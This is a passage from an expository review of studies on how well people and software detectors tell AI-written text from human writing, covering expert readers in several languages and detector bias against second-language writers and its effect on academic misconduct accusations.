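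Lay readers have done about as badly in other languages as in English. Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022, using quotas to make each panel resemble the country's population. Each participant who judged text saw 15 real news items in their own language and 15 from GPT-3, one at a time. They were right 51.5% of the time in the United States, 54.5% in Germany and 52.5% in China. Frank and colleagues conclude that most people were guessing. The differences between the three countries are too small to matter to a teacher.

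Newer models haven't made the task easier. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), 403 people in Japan read eight comments on government policy, one written by a person and one by each of seven AI systems. They were slightly more likely to call the human comment machine-written (48%) than the machine comments (44% on average). They called the comment from OpenAI's o1 human most often (59%, compared with 45% for the real human comment). Because the study used only one comment per system, the o1 result could reflect the particular comment more than the model.

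Zaitsu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 450 such comments, and it classified 99.8% of them correctly using the frequency of function words, pairs of word classes and certain phrase patterns. Unlike the readers, the classifier was given labelled examples. When readers explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned wording, sentence endings, conjunctions and punctuation, or just said that something felt unnatural.

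Milička and colleagues tested how immediate feedback affects readers' accuracy. They showed 254 native speakers of Czech, mostly students, 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of a Czech text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation. Half of the readers learned the answer after every pair, and the others got their results only at the end. Readers with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and the others 55.4%. If they had judged single texts instead of pairs, the equivalent accuracy would be about 61% and 54%.

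Feedback seems to have worked by removing wrong assumptions. Readers without it expected machine text to be formal, static and tightly connected, like an official report, and made mistakes when a human text was like that or a machine text wasn't. They made the most errors when they were most confident, doing worse than guessing at the top of the seven-point confidence scale. Readers with feedback were no less confident on average, but their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. This matters because teachers are more likely to accuse a student when they feel sure.

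Teachers haven't done much better than other readers. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues had new and experienced teachers judge a mix of machine-written essays and essays by learners of English. According to Milička and colleagues' summary of the results, both groups were overconfident, and the new teachers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weak ones, possibly because they didn't expect a model to write badly on request.

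### Five people who were good at it

The strongest evidence that some people can identify machine-generated text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They used 300 English non-fiction articles, most between 500 and 1,000 words long, in five batches of 60. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote the other half, matching each published article's title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers judged the articles one at a time, without seeing the titles. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict, and never learned which verdicts were wrong.

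Four of the readers hardly used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote the machine articles. They caught 56.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the 4.39 of the readers who were nearly always right.

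Five people who often used models for writing or editing judged all five batches. The machine articles came from GPT-4o, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, then o1-pro, and finally o1-pro with instructions to avoid the habits that these same readers had described. By majority vote, the five were wrong about one article in 300, a machine article by o1-pro that they took for human. This was about as good as Pangram on the same articles. Individually, they varied a lot:

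| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Disguised o1-pro articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

Reader 3 caught at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% when o1-pro wrote them and none when the o1-pro articles were also meant to sound human. A school that had tested this reader only on GPT-4o could therefore have wrongly trusted their verdicts on o1-pro. Reader 2, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch where Claude wrote the machine articles. Reader 1 wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the last batch.

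These five people were selected for their accuracy, so they don't represent everyone who often uses ChatGPT for writing. Russell and colleagues began with five readers. Four did about as well as guessing, and one, who edited model output every day, was nearly perfect. They then looked for more people with that reader's background. Ten editors and writers tried five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong, and five of the ten got at least four right. Four of those then reached 90% on the whole first batch and joined the study. So six of the ten experienced users failed to qualify, though their trial began with hard cases. The sample is also small, and all five were native English speakers judging professionally edited journalism. A first-year student's essay contains different mistakes and might lack some of the features these readers took as signs of a human journalist.

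All five were counted as experts because they did well on the first batch, so the other four batches are a fairer test. In those, a single expert caught 86% of machine-written articles on average and wrongly flagged 6% of human-written ones. Applied to the university's 10,000 essays, those rates would produce 430 correct flags and 570 wrong ones. An expert who expected few machine-written essays would probably flag less readily, but the example shows why one expert's opinion isn't enough for an accusation, even if that expert is far better than the average teacher.

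The vote did better because the five readers made different mistakes. If each of them wrongly flagged 6% of human articles, independently of the others, at least three would wrongly flag the same article about once in 500 articles. Real readers aren't fully independent, though, and even with no errors in 150 human articles, the vote's true error rate on such articles could be up to about 2%. Voting is also expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader about $2.80 per article, and the readers got through 8 to 12 articles an hour. Having five people read 10,000 essays of that length would cost about $140,000 and take about 5,000 hours. A panel makes more sense for the few essays where a student's degree depends on the answer.

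### What practised readers notice

In the English study, the poor readers suspected any fancy or unusual word, while the experts looked for words they knew the models of the time overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". The human articles contained more small errors than the machine-generated ones, but the poor readers believed that people write more grammatically than machines. They also tended to attribute any neutral tone to a machine, which is a bad rule for news reporting and led to many of their false accusations.

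The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, for example lists of exactly three things or the formula "not only … but also". They mentioned grammar and punctuation, originality, and the article's quotations in 22% to 25% each. One reader noted that the experts quoted in machine-written articles all talk the same way, and in the same style as the rest of the article. Only reader 1 noticed the recurring names. 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included somebody called Emily or Sarah.

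Some of these clues become outdated quickly. When Russell and colleagues switched to o1-pro, the readers relied less on single words and more on signs of a human writer, such as journalists' repeated use of "says", which the model varied with "notes" and "explains". Reader 3 took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a person, but o1-pro used all of them. The experts also cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for human articles they had wrongly flagged as machine-generated, typically because a journalist had used a word like "crucial" or "delve".

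Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' advice into a guidebook and had GPT-4o use it to judge the articles. The best version caught 78% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones, worse than most of the experts on both counts. It caught 3% of the disguised o1-pro articles, which were a hard test because o1-pro had used the same guidebook to decide what to avoid. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of those articles, so they were evidently using more than the advice they had written down.

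Experience with AI doesn't always make readers more accurate. Among the Czech readers, frequent users of language models did no better than people who rarely used them. One possible reason is that Milička and colleagues asked about use in general, while the good readers in the English study worked with text that models had written. One of the four poor readers in that study used models every day, but not for writing. The Czech passages were also much shorter, at about 100 words, so even practised readers had less text to judge.

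### Specialists in nine languages

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well people can do at best, so they chose 19 readers who should be good at spotting machine-generated text. They were students and researchers in language technology, from final-year undergraduates to postdocs, and nearly all were native speakers of the language they judged. Across 16 collections of texts, they were right 87.6% of the time on average. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows accuracy, where reported, after the readers rewrote the prompts to make the machine texts read more like human writing.

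| Language and texts | Task | Readers | Correct | With better prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic tweets in four dialects | Single text | 1 | 50.1% | not given |
| Arabic news (*Youm7*) | Pair | 1 | 92.7% | 52.0% |
| Chinese answers to questions | Pair | 5 | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| English summaries of peer reviews | Pair | 1 | 99.8% | not given |
| Hindi news | Pair | 1 | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| Italian news (GPT-4o) | Pair | 1 | 100% | 85.0% |
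| Japanese news | Pair | 2 | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pair | 2 | 79.7% | not given |
| Russian news | Pair | 1 | 100% | 86.5% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single text | 1 | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Vietnamese news summaries | Pair | 1 | 80.3% | 63.2% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pair | 1 | 50.7% | 47.3% |

The average comes mostly from tests in which readers saw pairs of texts. Only with the Arabic tweets and the Russian summaries did they have to judge a single text, as a teacher does. Readers correctly classified 50.1% of the Arabic tweets and 80.0% of the Russian summaries. Two-thirds of the tweets were machine-written, so someone who always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than the reader did. The reader caught about 43% of the machine tweets and wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones. GPT-4o's tweets in Levantine Arabic were the hardest, with only 15% caught. Tweets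 are very short, and one person had to judge four dialects, though nobody speaks all four natively.

The table does not reliably rank languages, because its scores also depend on who judged the texts and what kind of texts they were. In Arabic, English, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Vietnamese, a single person judged each set of texts, so the scores partly reflect individual skill. In Vietnamese, accuracy was 80.3% on news summaries but no better than guessing on the opening passages of Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suspect that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contain so much of it. The Kazakh readers saw only Wikipedia, so their 79.7% may reflect the encyclopedia more than the language, and one of the two was proficient in Kazakh but not a native speaker. The Japanese figure is uncertain because the paper gives 86.4% in its main results and 62% in its appendix.

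Some of the high scores also depended on layout. GPT-4o's Arabic news came in short paragraphs, while the human articles were single blocks of text, possibly because of how they were collected. The Italian reader recognised GPT-4o's articles by the title between double asterisks and the city name at the start, and was almost never wrong after two or three examples. A student could remove such traces from a chatbot's answer in seconds, so a score of 100% here is weak evidence that the reader could recognise the prose itself.

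In the test with better prompts, the same readers tried to remove the most obvious clues by telling the models to leave out formatting, include specific details and vary the structure. When they judged the new texts, their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. If they had judged all of these texts in pairs, 72.5% would correspond to about 66% on single texts. On *Youm7* news, the reader's accuracy fell from 92.7% to near chance. Practice still helped. The Italian reader noticed after 10 to 20 of the new articles that most began with one of a few stock sentences, and after about 100 that the models rarely used the passive, which is common in Italian news.

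The readers described much the same differences between human and machine texts in all nine languages, except in layout. Human texts were more concrete, with exact dates, names, figures and sources, while the models wrote in generalities. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood. Chinese school students wrote about being sad, angry or lost, while the models' essays were neutral or cheerful and moved from "first" to "finally". Some models mixed in other languages, so a Japanese text might contain a little Chinese or Korean.

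The models were also weak on local culture. Hindi journalists used idioms and words from Urdu that the machine versions lacked. Japanese news normally uses a plain style, but the models often wrote in the polite forms of conversation. In Kazakh, the machine texts kept ending sentences with the same phrase, were flattering about their subjects and contained few references to Kazakh life. Better prompts added dates and names but didn't make up for missing knowledge. When asked about Stephen King's *It*, the model attributed the novel to a well-known Kazakh author and made up a plot. A Kazakh teacher would notice these errors, but they wouldn't prove that a machine wrote the essay, because students can invent plots too.

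Experience with ChatGPT may matter more than the language of the text. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Guo and colleagues in which people who hardly used ChatGPT scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese, while frequent users scored about 90% or more in both. The people judging Chinese text were native speakers, while those judging English text were not. The test had only eight frequent users and nine others, so the evidence is weak, but it is the only result here on people reading in a second language. The Czech, Japanese and American studies all used readers judging their own language, so they can't show how well a lecturer who speaks English as a second language would judge English essays. All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Reader 3's accuracy collapsed with o1-pro, so the good results may not carry over to the models of 2026.

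### What readers prefer

People who can't tell machine text from human text may still prefer one of them. Wang and colleagues asked ten readers of Chinese, Russian and Arabic to pick the text they preferred from a human text, a machine text from the original prompt and one from the improved prompt, or to reject all three. They chose the human text about half the time. They mostly preferred it in collections where readers had found it easy to identify, but preferred a machine text in at least two-thirds of cases where readers had found it hard, such as the Arabic tweets and summaries.

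Wang and colleagues suggest that readers favour a text once they recognise that a person wrote it. Clumsy writing could also explain the preference, since it makes a machine text both easier to identify and less pleasant to read. The results for Russian news give some support to Wang and colleagues' explanation. The reader who identified every human article preferred the human ones, while two less accurate readers preferred the machine's versions of the same news. But these are only three people, and their tastes may simply differ.

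Preferences also depended on what the text was for. The Chinese readers found the human essays more sincere and coherent, and complained that the machine-generated ones were preachy. But on 100 emotional questions about topics such as break-ups and depression, three out of four readers preferred the machine's answers. The human answers came from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and some of them were mean.

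Readers' preferences affect their judgments about authorship. The Czech readers found the machine passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the easier one. Without feedback, their odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, the odds were still about three times as high. Poetry may be similar. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which readers were right only 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

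If readers assume that good writing is human, they may also assume that poor writing is machine-made, and could wrongly accuse people who write stiffly or unclearly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* does not establish how many of the accusations in Amazon reviews come from readers who can recognise machine text. A reviewer who calls a dull book AI-generated may have noticed patterns common in machine text, or may just have disliked the book.

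## False accusations against people writing in a second language

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they mistake second-language writing for machine text. The argument has four steps:

1. Detectors treat predictable text as machine-like.
2. People write more predictably in a second language, because they have fewer words and constructions to choose from.
3. Detectors therefore flag second-language writers more often than native speakers.
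4. Second-language writers therefore face more false accusations.

Suppose the student writes her paragraph on "The Necklace" in English without any help. She will probably choose words she is sure of, and a language model could predict many of them. A detector based on perplexity would then rate her paragraph as more machine-like than one by a classmate who uses more idioms. This may not lead to a false accusation, because the detector may not rely on predictability, her mistakes may make her English less predictable, or her teacher may ignore the flag. A detector might also flag learners more often for reasons unrelated to predictability.

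### Seven detectors and 91 TOEFL essays

An experiment from March 2023 made the argument widely known. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's classifier for GPT-2, on two sets of essays that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The first set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The second was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13, from a 2012 competition on automatic essay scoring.

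On average, the seven detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 (98%) got at least one flag. The 98% combines the results of all seven detectors, but even the best one flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Different Time, Different Language*, a follow-up study by Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026).

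Liang and colleagues then tested whether vocabulary caused the false positives. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. Perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones.

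The fall in flags on the TOEFL essays is stronger evidence than the rise on the American essays. ChatGPT put some machine wording into both sets, so a good detector should have given both higher scores. Surprisingly, detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often. They may have flagged the American essays more often partly because they picked up ChatGPT's own wording.

The same weakness also made the detectors miss machine-generated text. They caught up to 100% of 31 college admission essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language".

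Liang and colleagues call the study a pilot and describe its samples as relatively small. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but its cause is less clear. The two groups differed in age, country and task as well as language. The eighth-graders probably made spelling mistakes, which raise perplexity. Their essays had also been public for a decade, so developers may have trained detectors on them as examples of human writing. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, reports Turnitin's objection that the 91 TOEFL texts were under 150 words, and detectors do worse on short texts. Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old.

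The essays may have been flagged partly because they were written for an exam. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, trained a classifier on Russian texts and tested it on 18 splits of the data. In 17 of them, it flagged formal human prose more often than human texts in general, typically about 7% compared with 4%. Exam essays, like formal prose, often follow a set pattern. The experiment with the seven programs is therefore good evidence that nobody should have used them on short learner essays in 2023, but weaker evidence that writing in a second language caused the false flags.

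### Is second-language writing easier to predict?

Al Ali and colleagues measured predictability again with a newer model, Llama 3.2, on the same English essays and on Czech ones. They used entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

| Essays | Second-language writers | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL and American eighth-graders | 2.50 | 2.99 |
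| Czech: learners and schoolchildren | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech: advanced learners and pupils aged 16–18 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

The English result agrees with the 2023 experiment. The American essays had about 1.6 times the perplexity of the TOEFL essays. But in Czech, the learners' essays were less predictable than the schoolchildren's. The difference between the advanced groups was not statistically significant, with only 29 essays in each.

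Al Ali and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less predictable. If the student writes "The story show that pride cost more than the necklace", a language model assigns "show" and "cost" low probabilities because "shows" and "costs" are more likely there. Czech has many more word endings to get wrong than English, so errors may have a larger effect than vocabulary in Czech.

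If so, a learner's risk could increase as her grammar improves. The advanced Czech learners wrote more predictably than the ordinary ones, although the older native pupils also wrote more predictably than the younger ones. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Smirnov corrected the grammar of English learners' essays while keeping their content and approximate length. The corrections raised a trained classifier's score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as similar corrections to fluent native writing. People who write correctly but plainly may be at greatest risk from such a detector.

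Even experienced writers' prose may be more predictable in a second language. Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers submitted before ChatGPT's release and accepted at a 2023 machine-learning conference. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity, and the difference remained after adjusting for review scores. But the evidence is only moderately strong (p ≈ 0.03), and where researchers work is a poor guide to their first language.

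In the vocabulary experiment, richer vocabulary lowered the scores that the 2023 detectors gave, and Liang and colleagues noted that learners might paradoxically need AI tools to avoid looking like AI. Using a chatbot to avoid a false flag would probably backfire with current detectors, since Pangram flagged most of the older human abstracts that a model had rewritten in the University of Notre Dame experiment.

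### How much detectors depend on predictability

A zero-shot detector that uses raw predictability confuses careful human writing with machine text. Smirnov compared formal and informal human texts and calculated how often each statistic ranked the formal one as more machine-like. An unbiased statistic would do so 50% of the time. The rate was 91% for log-rank and 68% for average log-probability, but only 45% for Binoculars and 33% for Fast-DetectGPT. The last two compare a text with a model's predictions for that context, which seems to remove the problem. Formal writing isn't the same as second-language writing, but the result shows that even zero-shot detectors can avoid penalising predictable prose.

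It's harder to establish what trained classifiers use. Al Ali and colleagues compared the entropy of their texts with scores from Plagramme, a commercial detector, and from two kinds of classifier they had trained. The average correlations were weak, at most 0.2 in size, and the researchers conclude that modern detectors don't depend much on perplexity. Plagramme still flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores on those essays had almost no correlation with entropy, so something else must have caused the gap.

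But perplexity measured with an outside model may not reflect what happens inside a classifier. Smirnov found that when texts were the same length, a classifier's scores on human writing had no significant relation to perplexity under GPT-2. The scores correlated strongly (0.94 in absolute value) with a measure of how typical the text was according to the classifier's own internal numbers. The weak correlations in the Czech study are therefore compatible with a classifier that penalises typical writing in a way Llama's entropy doesn't capture.

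Park and colleagues avoided comparing different groups of people. They took 135,389 documents by second-language writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, together with the versions that native-speaking editors had produced at Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. Each pair has the same author and content, so a change in score must come from the editing. If detectors penalised non-native wording in general, editing should lower the share of flagged texts. For documents from before ChatGPT, the results were:

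| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa (for GPT-2) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing halved the flags from MAGE, a trained classifier, but increased those from the zero-shot detectors Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. MAGE's scores fell more in documents that editors had changed more, by an average of 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth and 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. Paying for editing could therefore lower an author's risk of being flagged by one detector and raise it with another, and the author may not know which detector a journal uses.

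The study can't show whether detectors flag second-language writers more often than native speakers, because it compares two versions of each document and includes no native authors. It also includes no commercial detectors. The extreme rates of 0% and 100% depend heavily on the thresholds. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. On their scale, the log-rank detector classifies a text as human only if its average log-rank is above 5.5, roughly as if every word were 245th on the model's list of guesses. The manuscripts' average score implies a log-rank of about 1.5, or fourth or fifth on the list, and almost no readable text, whether written by a person or a machine, would score above 5.5.

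*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) gives another example of how much the threshold matters. GLTR, which also uses token ranks, flagged 99.3% of the human texts in a general benchmark at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Whether editing raised or lowered each detector's scores is therefore more informative than the flag rates, and the 0.0% for Binoculars doesn't show that it is safe for these second-language writers.

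### Are learners flagged more often?

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample and better-matched groups than the 2023 experiment did. They tested 16 detection systems on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils aged about 11 to 18, including 10,664 by English-language learners. They used a regression to estimate how much being a learner changed the results, controlling for the pupils' gender, race and economic status and for the essays' length and perplexity.

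Ten of the 16 systems were significantly more likely to call a learner's essay machine-generated, two were significantly less likely to, and four showed no significant difference. Because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant with this many essays, Stowe and colleagues also calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the regression's predictions. Being a learner had a significant effect and contributed at least 5% in only four systems, all of which disadvantaged learners: Ghostbuster, Zippy, one version of BiScope and one of DeTeCtive.

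Three of those four systems were also bad at detecting machine text. On similar essays, Ghostbuster had an AUROC of 0.67, the DeTeCtive version 0.48 and Zippy 0.26. Desklib, the most accurate system with an AUROC of 0.99, gave learners and other pupils almost identical scores on average. A school could therefore avoid much of this bias by choosing an accurate detector. But that may not help outside American schools, since Desklib flagged 59% of the human passages in Ozaman's Kazakh tests.

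The regression already accounts for perplexity, so the remaining effect suggests that something besides predictability affects learners' scores. Detectors were much more likely to misclassify essays by non-White learners, especially male ones, than essays by White learners. But most systems were more likely to flag pupils who weren't economically disadvantaged than those who were. The expert readers Stowe and colleagues recruited were right only 45% to 53% of the time, but showed no significant bias against any group.

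Li and Wan studied 5,138 essays from a collection of English writing by people in Asia. For nearly all of the nine detectors they tested, accuracy varied with the writer's proficiency and with whether English was their native, second or foreign language. But they calculated accuracy over human essays and machine imitations together, so lower accuracy for one group could mean that a detector missed more imitations rather than falsely accused more people. Only 73 of the 2,569 writers were native speakers, so comparisons with that group are especially uncertain.

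In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against learners in three kinds of detector. With 100 essays in each group, Plagramme flagged 2% of ordinary learners' essays and 1% of schoolchildren's, a simple word-frequency classifier flagged 9% and 6%, and a fine-tuned encoder flagged 33% and 38%. Although the encoder showed no systematic bias, it was still unsafe to use, because it also flagged 76% of the 29 advanced learners' essays and 66% of the older native pupils'.

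Differences in file formatting can make a detector look biased against one group. An earlier version of that encoder flagged 48% of learners' essays and 28% of schoolchildren's. Al Ali and colleagues then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the encoder flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays, a higher share than for the learners. The description of the 2023 experiment doesn't mention any check for such differences between the TOEFL and American essays.

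After the 2023 experiment, Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Turnitin was testing its own product, but the result fits the evidence that short texts are harder to classify. A learner may still be falsely accused if a teacher pastes a 150-word answer into a detector without such a minimum.

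Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), employees of Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 samples. Their benchmark, *BAID*, shows lower detection rates for underrepresented groups. This disparity is the opposite of a false accusation, because they also had a model imitate each group's style, and the low rates mean that detectors missed machine text in those styles.

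Careful training may prevent bias against learners. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes the TOEFL sample as small and points to later work in which carefully developed detectors weren't necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Results from the American admissions essays written before ChatGPT support this for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. About half of the applicants came from universities abroad. Even if all the false flags had been on their essays, their false positive rates in the worst year would have been about 0.6% for GPTZero and 0.2% for Pangram. Some of these applicants were surely native English speakers, so the upper limits for second-language writers could be somewhat higher, but still far below 61%.

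### One threshold for two groups

Even a small difference between groups can have a large effect at a strict threshold. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for native writers, 0.5 for learners and 3 for machine text. The human groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen learner scores higher than a randomly chosen native writer only 64% of the time. The university first sets the threshold so that 1% of native writers are flagged, then considers a stricter one that gives learners the same protection:

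| Threshold | Native writers flagged | Learners flagged | Machine text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 75% |
| 2.83 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 57% |

At the lower threshold, the detector is more than three times as likely to falsely flag an essay by a learner as one by a native writer. If a fifth of the university's 10,000 essays come from learners, and 5% of each group's essays are machine-written, the detector falsely flags 76 essays by native writers and 64 by learners. Learners wrote a fifth of the human-written essays but receive 46% of the false flags. Unless the university counted the groups separately, it would see only an overall false positive rate of about 1.5%.

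The stricter threshold cuts false flags from 140 to 37, but the detector then misses 91 more of the 500 machine-written essays. Learners are still about four times as likely as native writers to be falsely flagged, because the rate for native writers falls too. The university could equalise the rates by using a threshold of 2.33 for native writers and 2.83 for learners, but it would have to ask students about their first language, and anyone who planned to submit machine text would have a reason to say it wasn't English.

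With a better detector, raising the threshold to protect learners lets through much less additional machine text. If machine text were centred at 5 instead of 3, the detector would catch 99.6% of it at the lower threshold and 98.5% at the higher one. The university could then give learners a 1% false positive rate and still catch almost as much machine text. This may be why the gap seems so much less serious with the best commercial detectors than with the programs of 2023.

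### Can training remove the gap?

Smirnov claims that no training method can remove this kind of bias while keeping a detector's ability to recognise text from new models. Smirnov argues that the encoder developers turn into a detector has a direction in its internal representations that orders texts by how typical they are, even before any training on labelled examples. In this view, fine-tuning mostly amplifies that ordering.

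In one test on text from unfamiliar models, a simple classifier on the encoder before fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.752, and the fully fine-tuned detector had 0.831. When Smirnov isolated what fine-tuning had added, that part alone had an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.60. So the same property that helps a detector recognise text from new models also makes it flag people who write typically.

The mathematical version has four assumptions:

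- A detector's verdict on human text depends only on how typical the text is, in the same way for every group.
- One group writes more typically than another, whatever the threshold.
- Machine text and that group's writing overlap in how typical they are.
- Other features can separate the two for a known model.

Under the first assumption, choosing a detection rate sets the threshold, which sets every group's false positive rate. In the two-group example, a university that wants to catch 75% of machine text has to accept false positive rates of 3.4% for learners and 1% for native writers. Rescaling the scores or moving the threshold can't change those rates while still catching 75%. The other features in the fourth assumption can avoid this trade-off for models the detector was trained on, but in Smirnov's tests they mostly stopped working on new models.

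The proof covers only threshold changes and detectors that rely solely on typicality. The broader claim about every possible training objective rests on experiments with six families of methods, mainly on three encoders, and Smirnov says explicitly that it isn't a theorem. None of the methods reduced false flags on formal human writing while preserving accuracy on text from both familiar and unfamiliar models.

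The first assumption is also weakest on unfamiliar data, where the claim matters most. One direction in the encoder's numbers was enough to reproduce at least 99% of a detector's AUROC on familiar data, but detection on unfamiliar data depended on three to ten, which gives a method more ways to treat the groups differently.

This bias mainly affects native speakers who write formally. When set to catch 90% of text from new models, one detector flagged 69% of formal essays from a collection it hadn't trained on. For essays by learners of English, Smirnov reduced the share flagged to 13% or less with two of the three encoders, even without labelled examples of such essays, but the third still flagged 46%. The claim that bias can't be trained away therefore doesn't apply to learners in the way the 2023 experiment might suggest, though 13% would still be much too high for a school.

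Protecting one group can also harm another. In one experiment, a strong penalty for flagging formal essays by native speakers cut the share of those essays flagged to 14% but raised the share for learners to 80%. Smirnov found that adding labelled human examples from a group helps that group, so a developer would need examples from every kind of writer who might use the detector.

Commercial developers may already be doing something similar. Pangram, for example, trains on human documents that resemble model output, and both it and GPTZero made almost no errors in Epoch AI's 2026 test, except on imitated styles. These results suggest that a detector that its company keeps updating can avoid much of the trade-off, unlike a free one that nobody has updated. They don't refute Smirnov, though, because the companies may have trained their detectors on output from the models in that test or close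 relatives.

### From a flag to an accusation

The experiments on learners counted detector flags, and a flag becomes an accusation only when somebody acts on it. If teachers follow up every flag in the same way, the gap in flags between learners and other writers would lead to a similar gap in accusations. Teachers could widen the gap by doubting learners whose English seems too good, or narrow it by disregarding flags on learners' essays because they have heard of the bias. None of the studies of learners' essays measured which of these happens.

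A flag on a learner's essay should carry less weight if the detector is biased against learners. In the two-group example, if 5% of essays are machine-written and the detector uses the lower threshold, 20% of flags on native writers' essays are wrong, compared with 46% on learners' essays. Flags would be equally reliable in both groups only if about 15% of learners' essays were machine-written, three times the share among native writers. A teacher who treats all flags alike would be far more likely to accuse an innocent student if that student was a learner.

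The risk also accumulates over a degree. Ardito calculates that an honest student who submits 70 pieces of work has a 50.5% chance of at least one false flag if the false-positive rate is 1%. At the learners' rate of 3.4%, the chance would be 91%. Both figures assume that the flags are independent, which is unlikely because one person's essays share a style. In practice, fewer students would probably be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A university might take a student's repeated flags as confirmation, even though they could all come from the same plain style.

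Some universities decided that detectors would wrongly flag too many papers. Do (2026), who runs an education technology company, recounts in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that Vanderbilt University in the United States switched off Turnitin's detector. The university had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin in a year and calculated that a false positive rate of 1% could mean 750 wrongly flagged papers. Do also mentions a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments, but with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 2%.

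An innocent student has few ways to disprove a score, because a detector doesn't point to a source that anyone can check. Ardito describes a student who cleared her name in 2023 with drafts that Google Docs had saved automatically, and another who had to pay for legal advice and a linguistics expert. Second-language writers may find this even harder, since they have to defend themselves in their second language. Do recommends that universities give real weight to drafts, version history and a student's ability to explain her argument, and that before using a detector they compare its false positive rate with their share of international students. But in an interview, an examiner would have to distinguish a student who doesn't understand her essay from one who understands it but struggles to explain it in English.

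## Writers and users in the Global South

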